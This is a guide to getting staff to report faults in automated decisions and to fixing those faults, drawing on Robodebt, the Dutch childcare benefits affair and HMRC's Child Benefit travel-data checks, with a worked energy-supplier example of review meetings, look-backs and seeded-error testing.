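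A manager needs to know whether staff stay silent because they are afraid or because they think reporting is pointless. A call handler who worries about being marked as a troublemaker may report a fault if their own manager can't see who sent the note. Anonymity won't help a handler who reported three faults last year and heard nothing back, because that person needs to see a fault fixed. As a rough test, the supplier could accept anonymous reports for a month. A sharp rise in reports would suggest fear. If few arrive and staff are still correcting wrong decisions every day, it is more likely that they think reporting is pointless or find the form too much trouble.

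### The research on employee silence

Lean Blog's *Is Fear the Only Reason Employees Don't Speak Up at Work?* (2015) relays a talk by the management researcher Ethan Burris, whose work suggests that futility may matter more than fear, though managers tend to assume that fear is the main problem. *Debunking Four Myths about Employee Silence* describes a survey of 439 full-time employees by Burris and two colleagues, which found no statistical difference by gender, education or income in how much people held back. So managers shouldn't assume that only the most junior staff are silent. This was a single survey, and it relied on people's accounts of their own silence.

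*Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes three studies by Morrison, See and Caitlin Pan that point to a sense of powerlessness as a reason for silence. Powerlessness could add to both fear and futility, since someone with little power has more to lose and less chance of changing anything. Two of the studies were surveys, which can't easily show whether powerlessness causes silence or whether bad managers cause both. The third was a laboratory experiment, which is better at establishing cause but less like a real job.

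The best-known finding comes from a 1996 hospital study by Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard. She expected nursing teams with better leaders to make fewer medication errors. But as Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises, the detected error rates in eight hospital units were higher where staff rated their nurse manager more highly. Her explanation was that a detected error rate depends on both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them. If one team makes 20 errors and reports 30% of them, its record shows six. A team that makes 12 and reports 75% has nine on record, despite making fewer errors.

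Edmondson used the term "psychological safety" for the open teams' shared belief that people can admit a mistake or raise a problem without being punished or humiliated. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* quotes a nurse in one of the punitive units who said, "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad."

Eight units is a small sample, and the correlation alone can't rule out that the well-liked managers' units really did make more mistakes. The study also concerned nurses' and doctors' own errors. A call handler who reports a software fault has less to confess but may be criticising a system that a director chose and is proud of, so I expect fear to affect reporting differently there.

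Some evidence comes from work closer to customer service. *Voice Flows to and around Leaders* (Detert, Burris and colleagues, 2013) studied credit unions, which are member-owned banks. Units performed better when employees took their concerns to a leader who could act on them, and worse when they took them to co-workers who could not. This too is a correlation, but it suggests that getting people to talk more isn't enough by itself.

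Managers may also not want to hear about problems. *Sounds of Silence* attributes organisation-wide silence partly to top managers' fear of negative feedback. When Canada's government introduced its Phoenix payroll system, which went badly wrong, employees who warned of problems were told they weren't being "team players", according to Queen's University's *Why employees hesitate to speak up at work*.

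### What Robodebt's staff reported

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used a scheme called Robodebt to claim back welfare payments. It relied on data matching and simple arithmetic, with no machine learning. The software took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights they were employed, often all 26 in a year, and compared the result with what they had declared.

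Suppose someone earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the second half. If the software spread that income over the whole year, it would count A$500 of earnings in every fortnight, including those with no earnings. It would then raise a debt unless the person could prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier.

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, saw that the new process did not collect the information needed to work out whether someone owed money. Officers had previously checked discrepancies themselves. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), Taylor raised concerns in early 2016 with a supervisor and an internal help desk, and then with an assistant director and a director.

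In January 2017 the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell, told staff by email that the department had not changed how it assessed income or calculated debts. Taylor replied that Campbell was being misled, and described herself as an employee "who has only ever raised concerns in-house". The Canberra Times reports that senior officials then met Taylor and assured her that they were considering her suggestions. She retired that July, convinced that nothing would change, and the scheme continued for more than two years.

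Other staff had similar experiences. Luke Baker, who reviewed disputed decisions, told the inquiry that the debts arrived without the explanation the debt team used to provide. Bannister's *‘Bizarre’ debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees* reports that employees who raised concerns were told "over and over" that the system was working as intended. The Post Office helpline gave a similar answer.

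In January 2017, an employee told a journalist about faults in the system, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. Among other faults, the employee said that the system counted the same income twice when it misidentified an employer, and that officers were not allowed to check the results against evidence people had already supplied. Within 15 minutes of learning about these claims, the minister had dictated a response that did not address the incorrect debts. The department publicly called the claims incorrect, but it also recognised that it needed to add a manual check.

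The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) concluded that Campbell had failed to engage with the concerns. Its report, quoted in the Goulburn Post, calls Taylor "absolutely correct in the points she made". The Commission did not assume that the staff who gave evidence were typical, and people with complaints were presumably more likely to come forward.

Taylor's efforts were mostly futile. She used every internal channel she could find and received polite replies. Johnson (2023) also describes late submissions from staff who would not give their names because they feared repercussions. Neilson (2026) reports in *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement* that another compliance officer, Jeannie-Marie Blake, sued the government in July 2026, alleging mistreatment after she raised concerns. These are allegations, not findings.

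### The Palmen memo

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax office wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud and demanded their benefits back. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The office used a self-learning model to select some claims for checks, but the warning described here concerned a fraud team's decisions about a particular group of parents.

In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, whose job was to make sure the benefits office followed the law, wrote a memo about those parents. According to *Aandachtspunten bij het PwC-rapport memo-Palmen* (2022), a report by members of the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, the office had routinely stopped payments on suspicion since 2006 and only afterwards asked parents for information. Many parents could not use childcare in the meantime. The country's highest administrative court had just ruled against the office.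 Palmen concluded that stopping the benefits of about 300 parents had been unlawful and that the office should compensate them.

The managers of the benefits office discussed the memo in 2017. They rejected the proposal, according to an official's note from 2020 quoted in PwC's *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het ‘memo Palmen’* (2021). DutchNews.nl's *Senior civil servants did see ‘explosive’ benefit scandal memo* (2021) cites press reports that the memo came up again at a crisis meeting at the finance ministry in June 2019. The government confirmed in answers to the Tweede Kamer that nobody took minutes of that week's talks. Nextens reports that the memo reached parliament only in 2020, after the MP Pieter Omtzigt pressed for it.

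In December 2024 Palmen became the junior minister responsible for compensating the parents, according to DutchNews.nl's *Former civil servant takes over child benefit scandal portfolio* (2024). An internal memo warned in September 2025 that parents were not receiving all the relevant documents about their cases. The ministry told de Kruif that the memo never reached Palmen (*Memo over niet-verstrekken toeslagenstukken bereikte staatssecretaris Palmen niet*).

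In both countries, people with the authority to act received a correct warning, so better training in spotting errors would have added very little. Both organisations had reasons not to act. Robodebt's savings were already in the government's budget, and the Dutch office would have had to pay compensation and, presumably, defend years of similar decisions. Palmen was a legal specialist whose job included giving this advice, so expertise and a formal role don't guarantee that managers will listen.

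A firm could require anyone who rejects a serious warning to write down the reason and sign it. This wouldn't stop a determined manager, but it would have been embarrassing to sign a statement that the averaged figure is accurate for people with irregular work.

### Running a review meeting

A regular meeting to review real decisions lets staff raise doubts without starting a dispute. The energy supplier might hold one for 45 minutes every fortnight, with six call handlers on a rota, an engineer who knows the software, and a manager who can change or pause a rule. These details are a matter of judgement.

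The group reviews 12 automated decisions. A program selects them at random, so that no manager can leave out the awkward ones. Two handlers read each file beforehand, in paid time, and each writes "accept", "doubt" or "can't tell" without seeing the other's answer. The group then discusses the cases where the handlers disagree or either has a doubt. The newest handler speaks first and the manager last. The chair opens the meeting by reporting what happened to the previous meeting's actions, and closes it by giving each new action an owner and a date.

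If all 12 decisions came at random from the full 20,000 a month, the meeting would soon seem pointless. With a baseline error rate of 0.5%, the chance that a set contains no wrong decisions is 0.995^12, or 94%. The group would see fewer than two errors a year.

It would be better to draw six from all decisions and six from those that customers have disputed. About one dispute in nine at the supplier is justified, so the chance of at least one wrong decision in the set is:

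1 − (8/9)^6 × 0.995^6 ≈ 0.52

Staff would then have a real error to discuss in slightly more than half of the meetings. The other six decisions are still worth including, because they cover customers who never complain.

Senior managers should take turns attending these meetings and should also listen to calls. The Royal Commission recommended that senior executives at Services Australia spend some time in frontline roles.

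### Looking for causes

When the group finds that a handler passed on a wrong refusal, it should ask what was on the screen, what rule the handler had learned and how long the call could last. It can also give the same file to three colleagues without telling them the outcome. If two of them also accept the refusal, carelessness is an unlikely explanation. The notes should leave out the handler's name and record at least one proposed change to the screen, the rule or the training.

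Hospitals have moved towards this kind of review culture. In Harvard Magazine's *Inevitable Mistakes, Avoidable Harm* (2008), Gregg Meyer of Massachusetts General Hospital describes an error as the system failing "both the patient and the provider".

A promise not to blame anyone can go too far, though. DutchNews.nl's *Civil servants ‘promised immunity from disciplinary action’ over childcare scandal* (2020) relays a report that the head of the tax office accepted a proposal from three senior employees in the department that handled suspected fraud, under which they would co-operate with an internal inquiry and would not face discipline. The head then drafted a memo stating that individuals had committed "no culpable actions". An organisation may need to offer some protection to find out what happened, but this agreement seems to have decided the question of blame in advance, for people with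 much more power than a call handler.

By contrast, the Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024) examined the conduct of 16 people involved in Robodebt and repeatedly found very senior leaders pointing to their peers, their own leaders and their junior staff to explain their own inaction. It reports that 12 of the 16 had broken the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times.

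A sensible rule would protect anyone who makes an honest mistake or reports one, but still allow discipline for someone who suppresses a report or misleads an investigator. The taskforce also recommends a way to raise concerns outside an employee's usual reporting line. A handler needs this most when the manager who would receive the report also approved the software.

### Publishing the replies

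A personal reply reaches only the employee who wrote the report. Publishing replies as well lets everyone else see whether reporting is worth the effort. The supplier could post a page like this every fortnight, without the names of staff or customers:

| What staff reported | What we found | What happens now |
|---|---|---|
| Customers with an apostrophe in their surname miss the discount | You were right. The software treats O'Brien and OBRIEN as different names | We have paused these refusals. An engineer is testing a fix |
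| The software refuses customers on prepayment meters | We found no fault. All eight customers started their benefit after the qualifying date | The refusal letter will now give the date |
| People who have just moved miss the discount | You are probably right, but we don't know why yet | Next update on 3 December. Until then, send these cases to Priya |

The page should include reports that turned out to be wrong, like the one in the second row. Unanswered reports should also stay on the page, with their age in days, although managers will dislike this.

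A reply also has to address what the person said. Taylor had said that averaging produced wrong debts, and she was assured that officials were considering her suggestions, but the assurance didn't address whether she was right. Officials could have answered her by recalculating ten averaged debts from payslips. The department had already done something similar in 2014, when it found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the manually calculated amount.

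### Call times and savings

Handling-time targets can undo this review culture. The supplier can leave any call that leads to a report out of the handler's average, instead of recording the extra minutes under a separate code.

If calls with a reported fault are left out of handling-time averages, some staff will report faults just to meet their targets. A handler who takes 50 calls a day at an average of 6.3 minutes misses a six-minute target, but reporting a fault on one 21-minute call would bring the average down to six. A supervisor can look for people who always report their longest call and never include anything that can be checked. But real faults also turn up on long calls, so the supervisor should read the notes before accusing anyone. A quota for reports would be worse, since staff would invent faults to meet it.

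Savings goals are harder to deal with because they affect the managers who receive the reports. Suppose the supplier's discount team has promised to save £500,000 a year by tightening its checks. A fault that wrongly refuses 40 customers a month contributes £72,000 of that. Confirming the fault removes 14% of the promised savings, and the team's manager has to explain the gap.

Robodebt had this problem on a national scale. Its managers measured success by the number of reviews completed and the amount saved. Throughout 2016, briefings to the minister reported record numbers and left out staff concerns. The government had budgeted for savings of A$4.77 billion, which made warnings unwelcome, but the scheme is estimated to have saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million.

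A firm can reduce the conflict by counting a refusal as a saving only after the customer has had time to dispute it, and by subtracting the saving if it later reverses the decision. It should also give the job of judging reports to someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the savings, though neither measure helps much if the board has already spent the money it expected to save.

### Too many reports, too little trust and too much talk of culture

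If 100 handlers each send two reports a month and each report takes 20 minutes to assess, the firm needs about 67 hours a month, or nine working days, to assess them all. If it invites reports without providing that time, staff will feel that reporting is pointless, which is the problem it was trying to fix. It can save some of the time by letting staff add a case to a known fault with one click. If it still can't keep up, it should say openly that it will answer reports of serious harm first and the rest more slowly.

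Staff who spend their time discussing errors may also come to distrust every decision. Review meetings could well have this effect if they looked only at disputed cases. The six drawn from all decisions should help if the chair gives them proper attention and tells the group how many were correct. Handlers who begin to doubt nearly everything need those figures more than encouragement to speak up.

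The objection I find most persuasive is that a culture programme lets managers avoid fixing the system. It can run for years without a deadline, and it moves attention from the software to the attitudes of staff. Robodebt's income averaging would have produced wrong debts however comfortable staff felt discussing it. Edmondson's work is also a poor argument for a company-wide programme, because she describes psychological safety as varying between groups of four to 20 people in the same hospital.

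Culture still mattered in these cases. Respondents told the Australian taskforce that their workplaces were hostile or resistant to critical analysis, and a better list of known faults would not have changed that. But a board should be suspicious if managers can describe their speaking-up programme in detail but can't name a fault it helped fix. Alongside the staff survey, the board can ask how many reported faults the firm corrected last quarter and how long the oldest unresolved report has been open.

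## Confirming the error, stopping the harm and finding everyone affected

The energy supplier's staff have reported that customers who have just moved home are missing the winter discount, and an engineer now has to find out why. The investigation involves seven jobs:

1. Reproduce the error on known cases.
2. Name its cause.
3. Estimate who else it affects.
4. Decide whether to pause the software.
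5. Run a look-back, a search of past decisions for everyone the error has hit, including people who never complained.
6. Put things right for those people without waiting to hear from them.
7. Tell staff the result.

Confirming the error, stopping the harm and finding everyone affected rarely happen in that order. Someone usually has to decide whether to pause the automated decisions before anyone is sure what caused the error.

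### Reproducing the error and naming its cause

The engineer reruns ten of the logged cases in a test copy of the software, using the software version and customer details from the day of each decision. If the engineer used today's details, a case might come out right only because someone has since corrected the record, and the handler who reported it would seem to have been mistaken.

Suppose all ten fail again, but the match succeeds when the engineer types in each customer's old address. The government list dates from the first of the month, so it has the wrong address for anyone who has moved since. "Customers who have just moved" usefully described the group but did not identify the cause. A good explanation also has to account for the nine in ten of those customers who got the right decision, which they did because they moved before the government drew up its list. It should also explain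 why the errors began when they did. Here, the supplier switched from a weekly list to a monthly one in September.

The engineer can then test the explanation on customers who haven't complained, picking 20 who moved after the list's date and 20 who moved before it. Unless almost all the failures are in the first group, there is another cause to find.

To reproduce a language model's error, the engineer can ask the same question 20 times and record how often the answer is wrong. If the supplier has already withdrawn the version that made the error, the saved transcripts may be the only evidence left.

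### The check that HMRC moved

In 2025 HMRC stopped Child Benefit for thousands of families who were entitled to it. The UK's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, gives the fullest account in *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). HMRC says its staff made each decision to suspend a payment, but data matching with travel records (not AI) largely determined whose payments they suspended.

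Parents generally have to live in the UK to get Child Benefit. They may have no contact with HMRC between a child's birth and 16th birthday, so a family that emigrates can keep receiving money for years. To find such families, HMRC used passenger details that airlines send to the Home Office before departure. These details show only an intention to travel, so they include people who missed the flight.

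In an HMRC pilot from March to December 2024, the Home Office compared a random sample of 200,000 claimants with its flight data and identified those who seemed to have been away for at least 12 weeks. Experienced HMRC staff then checked Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the payroll tax system, for signs that these people still had a UK job, and removed 12% of the matches. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 people and asked them to prove they lived in the UK. It found 61% of them ineligible.

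HMRC had planned to use experienced staff for the wider rollout in August 2025 too, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. The payroll check takes some judgement because a record may show a pension or an international employer. HMRC thought this too complicated for the temporary staff and moved the check to the end of the process. Operational, analytical and policy staff agreed the change at a workshop without a formal risk assessment, and no single senior official was responsible for the project.

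HMRC moved the check from the start of the process to the end, after it had already suspended payments. The check could then only reverse wrongful suspensions instead of preventing them. By October, HMRC had opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payments in all of them.

HMRC could have caught this early. It opened only about 2,000 enquiries in the first seven weeks, before speeding up in mid-September. When it eventually ran the payroll check on everyone, 22% had continuing UK employment. If the early cases were similar, checking 100 of them would have found about 22 people who should never have received a letter.

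Reproducing a single case would not have been enough, because the travel data was wrong in several ways. *'Deeply troubling'*, an article in The Detail, a news site that helped expose the problem, describes a woman who never travelled to Norway because the wedding was cancelled. In another case, a child had an epileptic seizure at the departure gate. Tina Pearson, a single parent in Yorkshire, had no passport and had never been to Spain, where HMRC said she had moved. An investigator who looked only at the Norway case might have removed cancelled bookings without fixing Pearson's problem.

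### Five years of data instead of one

According to the National Audit Office, the share of matches that HMRC confirmed as ineligible fell from 54% in the pilot to 38% in the rollout. Moving the payroll check does not by itself explain the fall, because both percentages include the people the check removed, regardless of when it took place. HMRC attributes the fall to a later decision to let people confirm their eligibility by phone, without documents. The payroll check it eventually ran was also simpler and more generous to claimants.

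Another likely reason is that the Home Office searched for absences over the previous five years in the rollout, instead of the 12 months it had searched in the pilot. Nobody had planned this change, and HMRC discovered it only after the rollout had begun. The share of claimants who matched was about the same as before, so nothing seemed wrong.

But a match rate doesn't show when people were away. Searching five years instead of one brought in older trips, which made HMRC more likely to question parents about an absence that ended before their child was born. It is unclear why the longer search did not produce more matches.

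Reading a few of the matches would probably have exposed the change to anyone who knew that the limit was meant to be 12 months. If the absences were spread evenly over the five years, four in five were too old, so three matches picked at random would have had a 99% chance (1 − 0.2³) of including at least one that was too old.

Call handlers could have noticed it too. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* describes a family who booked a trip to Portugal in October 2023 but could not go because of a serious illness. HMRC's letter arrived on 15 October 2025. Anyone who took their call and knew about the 12-month limit could have spotted the fault from the date alone.

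HMRC may now lengthen the period deliberately. Its chief executive told the House of Commons Treasury Committee in a letter on 2 September that this was among the proposals under discussion, with a safeguard to exclude absences from before the claim began (Marks, 2026).

### Who was most affected

Some families in Northern Ireland fly out of Belfast, come home through Dublin and cross the land border, which leaves no record of their return. HMRC opened enquiries into 826 claimants in Northern Ireland and, according to Marks, confirmed 744 of them (90%) as eligible. The proportion confirmed as eligible across the whole rollout was 61%.

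MPs asked why nobody had foreseen this. Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, suggested in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that the pilot had probably covered only about 140 cases in Northern Ireland, which may have been too few to reveal the problem.

This is hard to accept. If those 140 people had been like everyone else in the pilot, about 55 would have been eligible. The pilot's payroll check had already removed many people with jobs, so suppose the true share was 60%, well below the 90% that HMRC found later. About 84 would then have been eligible, and chance would almost never produce a difference that large. The pilot was probably big enough to show the problem if someone had compared the regions, and people who live near the border could have predicted it without a pilot.

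HMRC later identified the affected group more precisely. When it restarted the checks in March 2026, it excluded everyone in Northern Ireland. In April it resumed checks on those who had travelled to countries other than Ireland, because they were about as likely to be ineligible as people in the rest of the UK. Excluding the whole region permanently would have protected some people who were no longer entitled to the money.

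### Pausing before anyone is sure

HMRC realised in mid-October that removing the early check had caused mistakes, according to *Child Benefit*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Tomlinson, 2026). HMRC kept opening enquiries until the end of the month. In the week beginning 20 October it opened 5,240, more than in any other week.

If HMRC had paused on the 20th, it would have avoided about 5,600 suspensions. Based on the eligibility rate it found later, around 3,400 of those suspensions affected eligible people.

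Nobody knew that rate at the time, but a manager could have worked out whether to pause. Suppose 1,000 suspensions are about to take effect. If dropping the early check has done no harm, about 390 of these people are eligible, as in the pilot. If it has done harm, about 610 are, as HMRC eventually found. If p is the chance that it has done harm, the expected number of eligible people is 390 + 220p, and the expected number of ineligible people is 610 − 220p.

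Holding the suspensions back for a week means that both groups keep their money for that week. If everyone receives the same amount, the choice depends on how much worse it is for an eligible family to go without £1 than for HMRC to pay £1 to someone ineligible. Call this weight w. Pausing is better if:

w × (390 + 220p) > 610 − 220p

| Weight on £1 that an eligible family goes without (w) | Pause if the chance of a fault is above |
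|---|---|
| 0.75 | 82% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 1.25 | 25% |
| 1.5 | 5% |
| 2 | Pause even if there is no fault |

A weight of 1.5 or more seems reasonable for families without savings, because backdated money doesn't help a parent who can't buy food this week. HMRC could argue for a weight below 1, since it repays eligible families in full but may never recover money from someone who has moved abroad. At a weight of 1.5, the manager should pause on a 5% suspicion. At a weight of 2, HMRC should not have suspended payments before making enquiries, even in the pilot.

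HMRC could also have paused only the suspensions, as it did in October for its last 370 or so enquiries, when it wrote to people without stopping their money. Since March 2026 everyone has had at least a month to reply before HMRC suspends payments. This lets the investigation continue but means a few more weeks of payments to people who have left.

HMRC changed course in two to four weeks, much faster than Australian officials, who took almost ten months to pause their benefit cancellations. But HMRC was suspending payments to thousands of people a week. Stopping new enquiries did not help those who had already lost their payments, and about 20,800 cases were still open at the end of October.

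### Finding people who never complained

The engineer at the energy supplier now knows what caused the error and when it began. The look-back searches every decision since September for customers who moved after September's list came out, including any who have since switched supplier. It should start from the date of the change rather than the date of the first complaint.

Suppose the search covers three months and finds 114 people. The log contains 30 callers who had just moved and missed the discount, and 28 of them are among the 114. The other two had mistyped addresses, which are isolated mistakes. Comparing the lists tests the search, because if ten of the callers had been missing, the engineer would have the wrong cause or only part of it. The remaining 86 people found by the search never rang, and the supplier owes them £12,900.

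HMRC's look-back was good in one respect. It trained its new staff to do a simplified payroll check, applied it to all the open cases and had restored 5,327 payments by mid-November without requiring the families to prove anything. This suggests HMRC could have solved the staffing problem behind the original change in a few weeks, though the simpler check was less reliable.

Payroll records show only employees, so parents who were self-employed or not working still had to ring or send evidence. A look-back that relies on one set of records will miss anyone not in it, so a firm should work out who is missing and find them some other way.

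HMRC has since had to plan a much larger review of past cases, for an error in ordinary tax software. The State Pension goes up each April, and HMRC should have calculated a year's taxable pension as one week at the old rate and 51 at the new one. After a system change in 2010, its software used the new rate for all 52 weeks. According to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on State Pensions taxation* (2026), a summary of a letter to MPs, basic-rate taxpayers overpaid by an average of about £2 a year. Few pensioners would have noticed such a small amount, and because HMRC does not automatically refund overpayments of less than about £10, the error could continue for years without triggering a refund.

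GB News' *HMRC knowingly overcharged millions of Britons in income tax* reported that pensioners who wanted the money back at first had to contact HMRC themselves. HMRC has since decided to repay about 3.2 million people a total of £19.3 million without waiting for claims. Marks (2026) explained in a letter of 3 September that HMRC had first corrected most future calculations, on 25 August. Correcting the calculations before making repayments is usually right, because otherwise the list of people to repay keeps growing. But the repayments go back only to the 2020–21 tax year, because HMRC says its data can't reliably support going further. Anyone who overpaid before then has to ask for the money and provide evidence, which few people will do for £2 a year.

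Sometimes an organisation cannot identify the people affected by searching its records. About 500 families in England, including some who taught a teenager at home, may have missed out on Child Benefit or tax credits because of a change in the law in 2014. Cumins (2026), in *Backdated Child Benefit payments*, says that HMRC has no records of who they are and has asked for help spreading the word. Frontline staff can help find people in cases like this. A call handler who hears a parent mention home education could ask when it took place and how old the child was.

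### Complaints and compensation

Restoring the original payment through a look-back may not repair all the damage. If the energy supplier wrongly refused someone £150 and then chased them for it, it should also refund any late fees and correct their credit record. The supplier can use the engineer's list to do this without relying on customers to notice each consequence and claim for it.

HMRC backdated the Child Benefit, but people with other losses had to ask for reimbursement, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC to the Chair of Treasury Committee* (2025). By April 2026 HMRC had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation, an average of about £63. They were roughly one in 280 of those whose payments it had wrongly suspended.

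The low complaints and small amount of compensation that HMRC reported to the National Audit Office are not very reassuring. The complaints figure covered all of HMRC's compliance work on Child Benefit, so a rise from this one project could easily go unnoticed. A parent whose money has stopped is also more likely to ring and ask for it back than to make a formal complaint, and HMRC handled over 22,500 calls from people in the rollout. Compensation mostly follows complaints, so the compensation figure adds little further evidence.

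The number of calls was a better sign, but it was still hard to interpret because HMRC expected more calls as it opened more enquiries. Calls equalled 10% of open cases in the second week of August and 12–13% in the first half of October, an increase that would not have alarmed many managers. The callers' reasons would have been more useful. If handlers had recorded how many callers said they had never left or had come home by another route, HMRC would have had a count of probable errors by September.

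Replying was also hard work. For travel to most European countries, HMRC sent people a 14-page form with more than 70 questions, which it had not tested. HMRC could ask for evidence such as tickets for the return journey, which a family that never travelled would not have.

A flat payment of £25 to all 14,400 eligible people would have cost £360,000, or 0.6% of what HMRC says the rollout saved. Some of it would have gone to people who barely noticed the suspension, but it would also have reached parents who had borrowed to get through the month and didn't know they could claim.

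### How many families did HMRC wrongly suspend?

Published figures for how many people were affected range from under 4,000 to over 17,000. They differ partly because they cover different dates, and HMRC was still confirming people as eligible. HMRC told MPs that it had confirmed 3,673 by the end of October 2025. Tomlinson (2025), in *Child Benefit*, gave the figure for the end of November, and Marks gave the Treasury Committee one for the end of December.

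These early counts were also higher than the true figures at the time, because HMRC had included people it had screened but never opened an enquiry into, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). Marks gave corrected figures for each month in his September letter.

| Published count | Date it refers to | What it counts | HMRC's corrected figure for that date |
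|---|---|---|---|
| 3,673 | 31 October 2025 | People confirmed as eligible so far, with most cases still open | 2,500 |
| 14,994 | 30 November 2025 | The same, after most of the late payroll checks | 10,800 |
| 17,048 | End of December 2025 | The same | 12,800 |
| 13,700 | February 2026 | The first corrected count, published in March | 13,700 |
| Over 8,000 | April 2026 | Eligible people, leaving out the 5,327 whom the late payroll check cleared | 14,100 |
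| 14,400 | 27 July 2026 | The latest count, with about 100 cases still open | 14,400 |

The "over 8,000" comes from the National Audit Office's press notice and appears to be the 8,829 in its full report. That figure is misleading by itself because it leaves out another 5,327 people whose payments HMRC had also stopped. Adding them gives 14,156, which is close to HMRC's own figure for April.

The best estimate is therefore about 14,400 of roughly 23,800 people, though the true number could be higher or lower. HMRC accepted some people's word over the phone, and a few of them may have been living abroad.

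The 9,300 people whom HMRC counts as ineligible include some who never replied. In January Marks told MPs that HMRC deemed such people to have left the country. The ineligible total rose from 1,000 at the end of December to 9,600 at the end of February, which suggests that many of the 9,300 never replied. Most of them have probably emigrated. But Pearson ignored her letter because she thought it was a scam, and got in touch only when her money stopped. HMRC could estimate how many others like her it has missed by asking schools about a random sample of, say, 200 people who never replied.

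The order in which cases closed misled both sides, because eligible people hurry to get their money back and so their cases close first. In an early statement relayed by the advice site Revenuebenefits, HMRC was confident that it had been right to suspend most of the payments. In December, The Detail reported that only 4.3% had turned out to be claiming wrongly. The ineligible share of closed cases rose from 8% in December to 41% in February and now stands at 39%. In the restarted checks, almost half of the first 650 or so closed cases were ineligible, but HMRC had opened nearly 4,100, so that share may also change.

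HMRC has a reasonable case for continuing. It estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, or about £6,300 for each ineligible claim. That is between two and three years of payments for a family with two children, so the estimate presumably includes payments that HMRC would otherwise have kept making. It doesn't subtract the cost of correcting mistakes, and it counts any eligible person who never replied as a saving. Even so, thousands of people seem to have been receiving money they weren't entitled to, and HMRC had no other reliable way to find them.

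HMRC also quickly commissioned an internal audit. By mid-December the auditors had reported that the work lacked an owner and scrutiny, and that HMRC had failed to consult its customer service specialists. HMRC then moved the work under a directorate that specialises in service improvements and restarted with 50 cases a week, and a separate team reviewed every case. The National Audit Office thinks HMRC should keep trying new ways to use data. Marks now expects the checks to save less than the £350 million the government estimated in 2024.

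### Telling staff

The energy supplier should brief its call handlers before it writes to the 114 customers. A letter from an energy company offering £150 looks a lot like fraud, and some people will ring to ask whether it is real. The note to staff might read:

"Since September we have wrongly refused the winter discount to some customers who moved home, because the government's list still had their old address. We are writing to 114 people this week, and the letter is genuine. They don't need to send us anything. If a caller moved since September and hasn't had a letter by the 20th, send the case to Priya. Apart from this, the address check is working normally."

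The last sentence should stop handlers from blaming every failed match on the same fault. The request to send missing cases to Priya is there because the search may have overlooked someone, and handlers will probably be the first to hear from them. The engineer should keep the investigation open until those calls stop.

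## Testing whether the training works

Suppose the energy supplier runs a course to teach its 100 call handlers to spot wrong decisions. Three months later, 97 have attended, the average quiz score is 92%, and staff send 60 fault reports a month instead of 20. The supplier could get all three results without anyone getting better at spotting errors.

Attendance records show only who came to the training. Staff who score well on a quiz can explain automation bias, but may still miss a wrong refusal while an angry customer is talking to them. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) distinguish between knowing that language models make things up and catching a fabrication in your own work under time pressure. They cite a review of 16 AI literacy scales, only three of which tested people's performance.

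The number of reports is weak evidence that the training works, even though the supplier wanted more of them. Reports could triple because a software update tripled the errors, because staff are less afraid to report, or because they now suspect every decision. Reports could also fall because engineers had fixed the worst fault. Customers' outcomes would be better evidence, but organisations often don't know them. HMRC, for example, lacked data on claimants' experience of its Child Benefit checks.

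The supplier can get a clearer answer by placing known wrong decisions, called seeded errors, among real or realistic cases and checking whether staff notice them.

### Building the cases

The easiest way to make a seeded error is to take a past decision that someone has checked and change one thing. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) did this with summaries of company accounts, for example by swapping two digits or using a figure from an earlier period, so the right answer was always known. It tested an AI reviewer, but the method also works for people. The energy supplier could take a customer who correctly received the winter discount, put an old address in the record the software searched, and change the outcome to "refused".

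The correct decisions in the test need as much care as the wrong ones. Peh and colleagues recommend placing true but surprising statements beside the errors. The supplier's test might include a refusal that looks harsh but is right because the customer's benefit began a day after the qualifying date. Without cases like this, staff could score well by flagging anything odd.

Someone also has to check that the decisions labelled correct are correct. At a baseline error rate of 0.5%, a random set of 180 past decisions will contain about one unnoticed error. If several handlers flag the same "correct" decision, the supplier should review it before counting the flags as false alarms. If the handlers are right, the customer is owed £150.

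A test can begin with a run of correct decisions, because staff at work have usually seen the software get many cases right before they meet an error. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The review warns against applying these figures directly to practice, but they suggest reporting test results by experience, because an average could hide a group of new staff who accept nearly everything.

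To protect real customers, the supplier should run the test on a copy of its software that cannot send letters, move money or request credit checks. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI in Patient Portal* similarly argues for using an isolated but realistic system to test AI that handles patients' messages. The test files should have changed names and addresses, and ordinary-looking account numbers. If every seeded case has an account number starting with 999, staff will quickly notice the pattern.

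Many staff now have an AI assistant at work, which complicates the test. In simulations by Peh and colleagues, a language model given a faulty draft and its source corrected every error in all 15 runs. A handler who pastes the test files into such an assistant might get full marks without reading any of them. If staff use the assistant in their normal work, it makes sense to allow it in the test, then switch it off and ask them to explain a few answers.

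### Catching errors and leaving correct decisions alone

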